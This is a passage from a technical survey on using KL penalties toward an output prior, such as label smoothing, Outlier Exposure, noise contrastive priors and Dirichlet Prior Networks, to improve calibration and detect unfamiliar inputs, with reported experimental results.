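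The comparison at equal λ changes when there are many classes. With K classes and a hard label, the condition for KL(model‖prior) becomes ln(p/q) = 1/(λp), where q is the probability of each wrong class. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and λ = 0.1, the correct token gets 0.83 and the wrong ones share 0.17. The mixture formula for KL(prior‖model) gives the wrong tokens only 0.09 in total. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that adding an entropy term can make a model generate nonsense tokens, because the term raises the probabilities of very unlikely ones. This is compatible with the fading gradient, because the gradients of the NLL and the entropy term both shrink as a token becomes less likely, but the entropy term's gradient shrinks more slowly and ends up larger.

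Spreading probability can be the wrong aim. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) argues for penalizing high entropy, rather than low entropy, when a language model learns from demonstrations that a checker has verified. This penalty is a practical substitute for a loss that keeps the set of outputs the model can produce as small as possible.

### Better calibration, worse ranking

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, found that both penalties generally reduce overconfidence on familiar images. Under the mixture formula, this correction lowers confidence by a fixed rule, so the result is well calibrated only if the network was overconfident by about that amount. Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, point out that label smoothing is not a proper scoring rule, because its expected loss is not always lowest when the prediction equals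 the true distribution. They also warn that strong smoothing can lower the ECE while accuracy and NLL get worse.

Confidence scores are also used for selective classification, in which a model declines to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. The score must therefore rank correct answers above wrong ones. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, 2024) trained image classifiers and a model that labels each pixel of street scenes, changing only ε. Label smoothing worsened the ranking in every case, and more smoothing worsened it further. With at most 1% of accepted ImageNet answers allowed to be wrong, the models trained with label smoothing could answer for almost none of the images.

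This seems odd, since mixing every true distribution with the same uniform one does not change how they rank by confidence. Xia and colleagues trace the damage to inputs that the network fits badly. Label smoothing adds ε·(t − 1/K) to the gradient for each logit, where t is the true probability of that class and K is the number of classes. With ε = 0.1 and a thousand classes, this term pushes the top logit down with a strength of about 0.1 when the top class is certainly correct, and slightly up when it is certainly wrong. Right answers therefore lose more confidence than wrong ones. They found that dividing the logits by a measure of their overall size after training reverses most of the damage, because errors tend to have larger top logits than correct answers with the same confidence.

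### Inputs that the penalty does not reach

The loss for either method is a sum over training inputs, so two networks that make the same predictions at those inputs have equal losses for every λ, even if only one network's predictions widen in the gap between the bands. If predictions at different inputs could vary independently, nothing in training would favor the more cautious network.

Predictions at different inputs cannot vary independently, because the same weights produce all of them. Weights that hold down confidence at the training inputs can reasonably be expected to hold it down elsewhere. But even if this works perfectly, the target it extends to other inputs is the wrong one. With hard labels, two classes and λ = 0.1, the network learns to predict 0.955 at the training inputs, so a smooth continuation can at best give 0.955 elsewhere too. If only half of those answers are right,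 the average NLL is 1.57, compared with 0.69 for predicting 0.5 for each class. In the sine-wave example, KL(prior‖model) widens the prediction in the bands, where the noise level is known, and sets no target for the gap.

The architecture also limits what label smoothing can do. Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU classifier becomes certain along almost every ray from the origin. Their theorem does not depend on the loss, so it still applies after label smoothing unless the slopes of two classes tie exactly. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, likewise treat overconfidence as a built-in property of certain architectures, and they look for unusually large values in the layer before the output to detect it.

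Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) ran the clearest experimental test in *Calibration in One Go*, training the same image network with and without label smoothing. They measured NLL on altered images that keep their labels: rotated house numbers (SVHN) and corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also tested whether confidence separates familiar images from images in other datasets. The AUROC in the table is the percentage chance that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random image from another dataset, so 50 is no better than guessing.

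| Training images | NLL on altered images: ordinary | NLL on altered images: smoothed | AUROC: ordinary | AUROC: smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 5.29 | 2.19 | 94.8 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.03 | 1.03 | 84.0 | 72.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.70 | 2.54 | 71.9 | 74.4 |

Smoothing at the training inputs at least halved the NLL on altered images, with almost no change in accuracy. On rotated house numbers, though, the NLL fell only to about 2.30, the level of a uniform forecast over ten classes. Confidence also became less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs on two of the three datasets. The CIFAR-10 figure varies a good deal between runs, but the drop on SVHN is far larger than the variation. The CIFAR-100 gain is within the noise.

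Xia and colleagues found the same kind of failure with a mixture of ordinary ImageNet photographs and sketches of the same objects. They accepted only the most confident tenth of all predictions, about 9,100 images. Without smoothing, the model accepted 1,148 sketches and misclassified 74 of them. With smoothing at ε = 0.3, it accepted 2,362 sketches and misclassified 647. The penalty raised the model's confidence on unfamiliar images relative to familiar ones, but reversion to the prior requires the opposite.

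Calibration results are more favourable under natural shifts. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, with shifts such as a new scanner, hospital or region. Among models trained from scratch, combining label smoothing with the confidence penalty gave the lowest ECE on shifted images in seven of the eight tasks. Neither was as consistent alone, and the combination often worsened calibration on unshifted images. When the team recalibrated the models after training, no loss consistently beat plain cross-entropy.

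Language models also show some transfer. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) found that instruction fine-tuning made models overconfident on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and that label smoothing during fine-tuning reduced calibration error with little effect on accuracy. The benefit was clear for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3 model but much smaller for the 3-billion and 1-billion versions. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied such penalties only to training questions the model could already answer, since these caused most of the overconfidence. For Llama3-8B, this cut ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and the improvement extended to tasks outside the fine-tuning domain. Exam questions are only mildly unfamiliar to a model trained on a large part of the internet,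 so these results are weak evidence for how the penalties behave on inputs far from all the training data.

Shared weights therefore spread a general reduction in confidence to related inputs, but they do not make predictions wider as inputs become less familiar. That requires a loss term for unfamiliar inputs. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) describes the widely used remedy as training on stand-ins for these inputs, such as noise, corrupted images or pictures from unrelated datasets, and penalizing confidence on them.

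## Applying the penalty at inputs unlike the training data

A KL term at the training inputs sets no target for the gap between the two bands of the sine wave. To set one, the loss needs a KL term at inputs where nobody has observed an output. Such inputs need no labels, because the output prior takes the place of the label, but the designer has to decide where to put them. The loss then contains averages over two different sets of inputs:

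loss = E over training data [−ln p(y|x)] + λ · E over penalty inputs [KL(prior‖model)]

The penalty inputs come from a distribution with density p̃(x). Function-space variational inference also uses such inputs, known as context points. Papers on classifiers usually call them outliers or out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs from a different source than the training data.

### The best prediction of a fully flexible model

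Suppose that a model could set its prediction at each input independently of all the others. Let p_train(x) be the density of the training inputs, t the true distribution of outputs at x, and π the output prior. One input x then contributes the following to the loss:

−Σ [p_train(x)·t + λ·p̃(x)·π] · ln p + constant

This is the single-input problem again, with λ replaced by λ·p̃(x)/p_train(x). The best prediction is therefore a mixture of the truth and the prior, and the prior's share depends on x:

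p = (1 − s)·t + s·π, where s(x) = λ·p̃(x) / (p_train(x) + λ·p̃(x))

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove this result for a uniform prior over classes. They also interpret the share s(x) as the probability that x is a penalty input when penalty inputs and training inputs arrive in the ratio λ to 1.

With ten classes, a uniform prior and a label that is certain, the top class gets a probability of 1 − 0.9·s:

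| p̃(x) / p_train(x) | Top class at λ = 0.1 | Top class at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| 1 | 0.918 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.182 |
| 100 | 0.182 | 0.109 |

The penalty's effect at an input x depends only on the product of λ and the density ratio p̃(x)/p_train(x). The prediction is halfway to the prior where p_train(x) = λ·p̃(x). Spreading the penalty inputs over ten times the volume has the same effect at a given point as dividing λ by ten, so a value of λ from one paper is of little use with a different choice of penalty inputs.

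The formula also shows that using few penalty inputs where there is training data avoids most of the distortion that KL(prior‖model) causes in regression. In the sine-wave example, a penalty with λ = 0.1 at the training inputs widened the best Gaussian's standard deviation from the true noise level of 0.1 to 0.32. If the density of penalty inputs in the bands is a hundredth of the training density, the best standard deviation there is 0.105. In the gap, where p_train is zero, the best standard deviation is still the prior's.

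Where both densities are zero, however, the loss is the same for every prediction, so the network's predictions there depend on how its weights extend the pattern from elsewhere. No designer can densely cover all possible images. Dividing each axis into ten intervals gives 100 cells for a two-dimensional input, but 10^3072 cells for a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values. Methods differ mainly in how they handle this problem.

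### Perturbing the training inputs

The easiest way to get penalty inputs is to add random noise to training inputs. *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* (Hafner, Tran and colleagues, 2018) adds Gaussian noise to each batch of continuous inputs and suggests randomly flipping categorical ones. It applies λ · KL(prior‖model) at the perturbed inputs x̃, with a wide Gaussian as the output prior. The noise variance sets how far the penalty inputs lie from the data.

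Hafner and colleagues centre the prior on the label of the training point that they perturbed, so the network learns to predict roughly the right value at a nearby input, but with a wide distribution around it. The mean is trained as in ordinary data augmentation, while the width reverts to the prior. A fixed centre such as zero would pull every unfamiliar prediction towards the same value.

Added noise does not reach far into the input space, so the method relies on the hypothesis that high uncertainty near the boundary of the training data will spread to everything beyond it. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) had provided evidence for this in an experiment with two Gaussian classes in a plane, where confidence was penalized at 100 random points. When the points came from a square 100 units wide, the network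 stayed overconfident near the training data. When they came from a square 40 units wide, confidence was high only around the training data and low in the rest of the larger square. The smaller square has 6.25 times as many penalty points per unit area around the data, where the network has to learn the boundary.

The larger square is still finite, and by the theorem of Hein and colleagues, a ReLU classifier becomes certain far enough beyond it, barring tied slopes. The boundary hypothesis can therefore hold for such classifiers only over a limited distance.

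Hafner and colleagues tested their method mainly on active learning, in which a model starts with few labels and repeatedly chooses which inputs to have labelled next. Good choices are inputs with high epistemic uncertainty and low noise. A model that is overconfident in a gap in the training data tends not to choose points there, so it collects worse data. They compared a deterministic network that predicts a mean and a variance, a Bayesian network with a distribution over the weights of its last layer, and the same Bayesian network with the noise-based penalty replacing its usual KL term over weights. In the Bayesian version, the penalty acts on the distribution of the predicted mean, which represents epistemic uncertainty alone.

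On a one-dimensional sine curve, the models could get labels only in two bands and were tested on all the points they had not been trained on. They started with ten labels and added one at a time. The two networks without the penalty overfitted early. Over five runs, the ordinary Bayesian network ended with an average NLL of 10.3 and the deterministic network with 1.3 × 10⁸. A few wrong predictions with extremely narrow distributions can produce a value that large. The penalty lowered both the NLL and the error of the predicted mean.

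A repeat of the experiment used a dataset of 700,000 flights, with eight input variables and the delay in minutes as the output. The models started with ten labels and added ten at a time. The Bayesian networks with and without the penalty had similar NLL on the points they had already seen, but the one with the penalty did much better on later flights. The penalty reduced the Bayesian network's error for every noise variance from 0.1 to 1.0 and gave the best NLL for all variances below 0.6, so the benefit did not depend on careful tuning of the noise.

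The benefit disappears when data are plentiful. After training on all 700,000 flights, the Bayesian network had an NLL of 4.38 both with and without the penalty. Its root mean squared error was 24.71 minutes with the penalty and 24.59 without, so the penalty did almost no harm. Hafner and colleagues point out that uncertainty estimates are unnecessary when a large dataset resembles the test data.

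Their derivation from the ELBO produces KL(model‖prior), but they trained with KL(prior‖model). The direction made no significant difference in preliminary experiments, and they leave the question open. The gradient of KL(model‖prior) fades in a confident classifier, but not in their Gaussian regression networks. For a prior with standard deviation 1 and a prediction with the same mean, the derivative of KL(model‖prior) with respect to ln σ is σ² − 1. This tends to −1 as the prediction becomes very narrow, so the penalty still pushes σ up.

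Noise is a weaker choice for images. Suppose an input has 100 independent features with variance 1, and the added noise has variance 0.5. The density of perturbed inputs is about 0.027 times the training density at a typical training point, and about 113 times the training density at a typical perturbed point. With λ = 0.1, the prior's share is 0.3% at the first point and 92% at the second. The penalty therefore barely disturbs the fit, but a network can also easily distinguish noisy inputs from clean ones, and may learn only that. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) found this problem in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. When they used noise-distorted images as penalty inputs, the classifier soon memorized the noise pattern and detected new kinds of unfamiliar image no better than before.

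Ran, Xu and colleagues (2020) report an apparently contrary result in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Samples via Variational Auto-encoder with Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, which applies the noise-based penalty to the codes of a variational autoencoder, using KL(model‖prior). They report an AUROC of 1.000 for separating clothing images from digits and CIFAR-10 from house numbers. But they got the same score after swapping the roles of clean and noisy images in training, so the result is hard to attribute to noise standing in for unfamiliar data. They also write that Gaussian noise cannot capture the characteristics of such data in real applications.

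### Generating samples at the boundary

Lee and colleagues wanted penalty inputs close to the training data without relying on a fixed noise recipe, so they trained the classifier together with a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator produces artificial inputs, a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and the generator learns to make the two harder to tell apart. Lee and colleagues added λ · KL(uniform‖model) to the losses of both the generator and the classifier. In the generator's loss, this term favours samples for which the classifier's prediction is already close to uniform, while the usual GAN term keeps samples from drifting far from the data. Together, the two terms push samples towards the sparse edge of the training data. Training alternates between the discriminator, the generator and the classifier.

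The confidence threshold for a 13-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 was set so that 95% of familiar images passed. The share of unfamiliar scene photographs that fell below it rose from 14.0% with ordinary training to 39.1% with the joint method. For a network trained on house numbers, the share rose from 46.3% to 98.9%. The joint method did not reduce classification accuracy.

These gains depend on a favourable set-up, because the team used 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset to choose λ and other settings. Hendrycks and colleagues ran the same code with its default settings on test images not used for tuning. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 88.1 with ordinary training and 89.6 with the GAN. On CIFAR-100, it was 67.2 with ordinary training and 69.3 with the GAN.

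*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) reports that, even after much tuning, the generator's samples did not follow the whole boundary of the training data. The weight λ sets both how strongly the classifier must revert to the prior and, as *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) explains, how close the samples lie to the boundary, so a designer cannot adjust the two separately.

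### Using real outliers

Real data from another source is easier to get than a good generator. In Outlier Exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues use such data to continue training a trained classifier for a few passes, adding to the loss λ times the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction on each outlier. As with label smoothing, this amounts to a KL(uniform‖model) penalty. They chose λ = 0.5 for images and λ = 1 for text early on, using separate validation outliers, so that the effect on accuracy was negligible. When the classes are unbalanced, they suggest using the class frequencies as the target instead.

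For small images, the team took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, and removed every picture that also appears in the CIFAR datasets. For larger images, it used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, and for text classifiers, it used sentences from Wikipedia. The test outliers came from other datasets.

| Training data | Outliers | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, Outlier Exposure |
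|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet-22K | 66.5 | 90.6 |
| TREC (questions) | Wikipedia | 82.1 | 99.3 |
| SST (film reviews) | Wikipedia | 61.6 | 89.3 |

Real outliers also worked better than the GAN in a direct comparison. Fine-tuning the GAN-trained networks with them raised the AUROC from 89.6 to 97.2 on CIFAR-10 and from 69.3 to 77.9 on CIFAR-100.

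Hendrycks and colleagues then varied the outliers and found that variety mattered more than quantity. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million images barely reduced detection performance. But for a CIFAR-10 classifier, outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes gave an average score of 78.5 on a precision-recall measure, while outliers from 30 classes gave 85.1, and going to 50 classes added only 0.2. The ten CIFAR-10 classes hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier when used as outliers. In the text experiments, detection improved after the team processed the outliers to look more like the training text. Without this, the network could use easy cues to separate the two sets, as it did with noise. Giving more weight to difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest cases but slightly worsened detection of plain noise.

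In the paper's one direct test of calibration, Hendrycks and colleagues mixed unfamiliar inputs, which have no correct class, into the test set and adjusted each classifier's confidence after training by temperature scaling. The calibration error was lower with both Outlier Exposure and temperature scaling than with temperature scaling alone. The density-ratio formula predicts this when the test outliers lie where the training outliers were dense.

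### Searching for overconfident regions

Outlier collections are rare outside images and text. For a table of house prices, it is unclear what an unrelated dataset would be. Willette, Lee and Hwang (2021), in *Improving Uncertainty Calibration via Prior Augmented Data*, therefore train a second network to generate inputs for the penalty from the training inputs. It encodes each point in a batch, averages the codes of neighbouring points, and decodes the average into a distribution over new inputs. Averaging neighbours tends to put samples in the gaps between clusters. The network's loss has one term that favours inputs where the main model's prediction has low entropy, so that the penalty is applied where the model is overconfident. A second term favours varied samples, and a third keeps the samples close to the training points they came from.

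At each generated input x̃, the main model pays λ(x̃) · KL(model‖prior), with a weight that grows with the distance to the nearest training point:

λ(x̃) = 1 − exp(−distance² / 2ℓ²)

The constant ℓ sets the distance scale. The weight is 0.12 at a distance of ℓ/2, 0.39 at ℓ and 0.86 at 2ℓ. A generated point that coincides with a training point has zero weight and adds no penalty, which protects the fit without requiring the generator to avoid the training region.

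In regression, Willette and colleagues measured the divergence from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the same mean as the current prediction, so the penalty widens the prediction without moving its mean. They wanted to raise uncertainty while keeping a network's ability to generalize, and a network's extrapolated mean may well be better than the prior's. Hafner and colleagues centred the prior on a nearby label for much the same purpose.

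The method was tested on eight standard regression datasets. Each dataset was grouped into ten clusters, and enough whole clusters were held out to make up at least a fifth of the points, with the rest used for training. This was repeated ten times per dataset. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) for a deep ensemble, which is a set of separately trained networks that predict jointly, and for a Gaussian process trained on the same data.

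| Dataset | Ensemble | Ensemble with penalty | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 6.83 | 3.61 | 3.81 |
| Concrete | 8.34 | 5.13 | 4.44 |
| Energy | 10.73 | 3.24 | 6.74 |
| Kin8nm | −1.03 | −0.38 | −0.50 |
| Naval | −0.42 | −2.81 | −3.55 |
| Power | 3.12 | 3.12 | 4.14 |
| Wine | 2.18 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Yacht | 2.39 | 3.78 | 4.31 |

The penalty helped most where the ensemble failed badly. On Energy, the ensemble's NLL varied by 23 between splits without the penalty and by only 0.6 with it, so much of the improvement comes from avoiding a few very bad results. On Kin8nm and Yacht, the ensemble already extrapolated well, and the penalty made its predictions needlessly wide. The Gaussian process also did worse than the plain ensemble on both. Reverting to a prior widens the prediction whether or not the extrapolation would have been correct. Across four kinds of model and all eight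 datasets, the penalty improved the NLL in 21 of 32 comparisons and the calibration error in 22.

Willette and colleagues also trained on New York property sales from 2008 and 2009 and tested on each later year up to 2019. The penalty improved likelihood and calibration under this natural shift over time. They also ran an ablation that removed parts of the generator's loss, and the results suggest that the search for overconfidence contributes less than its place in the design implies. Without the overconfidence term, the NLL was about the same on most datasets, and they describe the term as optional.

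### Noise as an extra class

With a uniform prior, low confidence can have two causes. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives its top class a probability of 0.55. By the density-ratio formula, the input may be familiar but have an ambiguous label, or it may have an obvious label but lie where the penalty inputs are dense enough to give the prior a weight of one half. A user deciding whether to collect a better label or distrust the model would want to know which.

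An extra class separates the two cases. The designer labels all penalty inputs as class K + 1 and trains with the ordinary NLL. At the optimum, the extra class gets probability s(x), the prior's share, and the other K probabilities add up to 1 − s(x). Spreading the extra class's probability evenly over the K real classes recovers the prediction of Outlier Exposure. The two methods performed almost equally when Bitterwolf and colleagues compared them with the same network, training schedule and outliers. Averaged over five combinations of datasets, an ordinary classifier gave 60.8% of unfamiliar images a confidence above the threshold that 95% of familiar images pass. Outlier Exposure reduced this miss rate to 19.5%, and an extra class reduced it to between 19.3% and 19.6%, depending on the score.

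*ContraMap* (Le and Zhi, 2026) uses an extra class to build maps for robots. The map labels every point in space as, for example, "free" or "occupied", and the robot needs to know which regions its sensors have not covered. Le and Zhi draw random points from the whole environment, label them "uncertain", and train a softmax classifier on features that measure closeness to a set of reference points. If the random points are uniformly distributed and the density of observations falls with distance from the data, the probability of the "uncertain" class rises with distance, as the variance of a Gaussian process does.

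On a standard indoor map, the method took 2.5 seconds to train and 0.2 seconds to produce the map, compared with 288 and 65 seconds for a Bayesian version of the same kind of map. It was nearly as accurate in telling free from occupied space, with an AUROC of 0.963 against 0.969. The numerical tests cover only the accuracy and speed of the maps. Le and Zhi show the uncertainty only in pictures, where unobserved and hidden regions stand out. The extra class's probability ranks inputs by how unfamiliar they are, but Le and Zhi don't claim that it is calibrated.

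Uniform noise can work here because a room has only two or three dimensions. Using as many noise points as observations gave good maps of large spaces but damaged the result on tabletop scenes with many objects, so Le and Zhi cut the noise to 2.5% of the data and drew more of it near objects. They conclude that the choice of noise can significantly affect both the map and the uncertainty.

### Kinds of unfamiliarity that the penalty inputs miss

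The main objection to all these methods is that they protect only against the kinds of unfamiliarity present in the penalty inputs. In an early example, Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as penalty inputs. At the 95% threshold, it then caught 99.8% of other house numbers, up from 13.7%, but its detection rates for two sets of ordinary photographs fell from 13.6% to 9.9% and from 14.0% to 10.5%. When they instead trained a house-number classifier with CIFAR-10 images as penalty inputs, it caught at least 99.9% of every kind of unfamiliar input tested, including Gaussian noise. The varied photographs were evidently more useful as penalty inputs than the house numbers.

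A broad outlier collection narrows the problem without removing it. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from OpenImages, a large collection of varied photographs, and tested it on several unseen sources:

| Unfamiliar test images | Missed, ordinary training (%) | Missed, Outlier Exposure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth noise | 65.8 | 0.0 |
| Classroom scenes | 50.0 | 0.0 |
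| Celebrity faces | 76.0 | 0.5 |
| House numbers | 47.9 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4 | 54.1 |

The penalty nearly eliminates misses on images that have little in common with the ten training classes. It helps only slightly on CIFAR-100, where some new classes look much like the old ones, as pickup trucks do with trucks. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, the miss rate rose from 80.6% to 84.6% with the penalty. Inputs that resemble the training classes may matter most in practice. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system given a case of a new disease, which will probably resemble the known ones.

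Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the features separating familiar data from one set of outliers often do not separate it from another. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers in an extra class for unfamiliar objects. The network put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the extra class, but it failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In another experiment, Outlier Exposure improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of most new kinds of object but not of handwritten digits, even though digits look nothing like the photographs it was trained on.

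Drawing the outliers from the same source as the training data does not solve this. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses 100 ImageNet classes for training and 800 others as outliers. Outlier Exposure still had a false-positive rate of 69.2% on the unfamiliar test sets. A new variant lowered this to 63.6%, but its AUROC fell from 85.8 to 80.8, which means it did worse overall across thresholds despite improving at the one used to measure false positives.

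Other recent work tries to supply outliers near the training classes. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes MixOE, which blends each training image with an outlier and trains the network to give low confidence on the blend. This places penalty inputs between the two sets, where the density of plain outliers may be close to zero. *BootOOD* (2025) instead builds artificial outliers from the network's own features of familiar images, on the grounds that even carefully chosen external outliers may not match the fine distinctions of the task. Both methods assume that new inputs will differ from old ones in ways the training data already suggest.

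Benchmarks can also hide the problem when test outliers resemble the training ones. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) therefore splits its outlier datasets into two groups and always takes the penalty inputs from the group it does not use for testing. A user who knows which outliers to expect can instead train on them. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a plant-disease benchmark, includes a classifier trained with an extra class of known outliers, but treats its result as a rough upper limit because knowing the outliers in advance is such a demanding assumption in practice.

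The penalty can also do harm when it is applied to too wide a range of inputs. Some unfamiliar inputs still have a correct label, such as a photograph of a dog in fog. Li and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Outlier Exposure to one trained normally. The penalty lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on altered images that keep their labels. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, but Bitterwolf and colleagues saw almost no change there (95.2% and 95.1%), so this second drop depends on the set-up.

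A likely cause is the gradient of KL(uniform‖model), which is p_k − 1/K for the logit of class k. Gradient descent therefore lowers the logits of classes with probability above 1/K and raises the logits of those below it. *AOE* (2026) proves that this shrinks the differences between logits, and calls the effect over-softening. Since the model uses the same weights for all inputs, the shrinkage can spread from outliers to images of dogs in fog.

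A penalty that preserves the order of the classes should reduce accuracy less. Willette and colleagues found that directly raising the entropy of class probabilities reduced accuracy. They instead gave the network an extra output that acts as a temperature and trained it to rise at the generated inputs. Dividing all logits by this temperature flattens the prediction without changing which class comes first. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this lowered the ECE of a deep ensemble from 0.26 to 0.14 and its NLL from 2.06 to 1.69, but accuracy still fell from 52% to 48%.

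## Penalties towards a flat Dirichlet distribution

An extra class for unfamiliar inputs helps a user tell whether low confidence comes from an ambiguous label or from a lack of training data. A network can also make this distinction by outputting a distribution, usually a Dirichlet, over lists of class probabilities instead of a single list. The KL penalty then pushes this distribution towards the flat Dirichlet, which treats every list of class probabilities as equally likely.

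### A distribution over class probabilities

A Dirichlet distribution for K classes has K positive parameters α₁, …, α_K, called concentrations. Its density at a list of class probabilities p₁, …, p_K is proportional to the product of the terms p_k^(α_k − 1). Let S be the sum of the concentrations. The mean probability of class k is m_k = α_k/S, so the ratios between concentrations set the prediction. For a fixed mean, a larger S makes the lists cluster more tightly around it, because the variance of p_k is m_k(1 − m_k)/(S + 1).

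| Concentrations | Mean probabilities | Standard deviation of p₁ | Entropy of the mean | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.08 | 1.10 | 0.03 |
| (30, 1, 1) | 0.94, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

The first row is the flat Dirichlet, which suits an input the network has no evidence about. The second row suits a familiar input where the three classes overlap. The probabilities there are almost certainly close to one third each, just as a coin that lands heads in half of many tosses is almost certainly close to fair. The third row suits a familiar input with a clear label. The last column gives the mutual information, which is the entropy of the mean minus the average entropy of lists drawn from the Dirichlet. It measures the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the right list.

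A softmax classifier returns only the mean, so it cannot distinguish the first row from the second. NLL and ECE also depend only on the mean, so experiments with Dirichlet networks mostly test whether some measure of spread can detect unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers.

### Prior Networks

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, trained a network to produce these three shapes. Each concentration is the exponential of a logit, which makes the mean equal to the usual softmax output. Cross-entropy cannot set the sum S, because adding the same constant to every logit changes S and leaves the mean as it was. The loss therefore needs a target for the whole distribution:

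loss = E over training data [KL(sharp‖model)] + λ · E over penalty inputs [KL(flat‖model)]

The sharp target puts nearly all its density near certainty in the labelled class. The second term works like Outlier Exposure, but it flattens the distribution over lists of class probabilities instead of the list itself.

The entropy of an ordinary network's predictions separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 90.8. The spread of the Prior Network's Dirichlet distribution achieved 98.5. The entropy of the Prior Network's predictions did almost as well, at 98.2, because few CIFAR-10 images are ambiguous.

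To create ambiguity, the pair added heavy noise to images of digits in both training and testing, then tested how well each network could separate them from handwritten characters of other alphabets. The ordinary network's AUROC fell from 98.8 to 58.4. The differential entropy of the Dirichlet (the entropy of its density) still reached 99.8. But the mutual information of the same Dirichlet scored 22.3, far worse than guessing, because it usually ranked the noisy digits as less familiar than the other characters.

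### Why the direction of the KL matters here

In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2019) traced such failures to the direction of the KL divergence. For example, three classes may be equally likely at an input, while the sharp target has a concentration of 101 for the labelled class and 1 for each of the others.

1. The training data supply labels, not class probabilities. Across many similar examples, a third have the target (101, 1, 1), a third (1, 101, 1) and a third (1, 1, 101).
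2. KL(target‖model) is the average, over the target, of ln(target) − ln(model). Only the second part depends on the model, and it is linear in the target. Averaging the loss over the three labels therefore has the same effect as using one target, the average of the three densities.
3. That average has three peaks, each near certainty in a different class. The right target would have one peak at equal probabilities.
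4. The model can output only one Dirichlet, and this KL heavily penalizes low density wherever the target has mass. The best fit spreads out to cover all three peaks, with concentrations of about (0.22, 0.22, 0.22).

Those concentrations sum to 0.66, compared with 3 for the flat Dirichlet, and the mutual information is 0.66, compared with 0.27. A familiar but ambiguous input thus appears less familiar than an input from outside the training region, which would explain the score of 22.3.

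Swapping the arguments removes the problem. KL(model‖target) averages ln(model) − ln(target) over the model, so averaging over labels averages the logarithms of the three targets. Because the logarithm of a Dirichlet density is linear in its concentrations, up to a constant, the averaged target is a single Dirichlet with the average concentrations, (34.3, 34.3, 34.3), which has one sharp peak at equal probabilities. If the labels split 80 to 20 between the first two classes, the target is (81, 21, 1). Malinin and Gales stress that KL(target‖model) would be sensible if the right Dirichlet were known for every input; the problem comes from combining it with single labels.

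The change had a large effect on classification error:

| Training images | Ordinary network (% error) | Prior Network, KL(target‖model) | Prior Network, KL(model‖target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 4.3 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.0 | 14.7 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.4 | not reported | 28.1 |

Detection of unfamiliar images also improved, but by less. With CIFAR-100 images as penalty inputs for a CIFAR-10 classifier, KL(target‖model) gave AUROCs of 91.6 to 97.8 on three other datasets, and KL(model‖target) gave 95.7 to 98.2. Changing the direction did not stop the results from depending on the penalty inputs. A CIFAR-100 classifier trained with small ImageNet pictures as penalty inputs detected scene photographs perfectly, but its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 57.8, compared with 76.5 for an ensemble of five ordinary networks.

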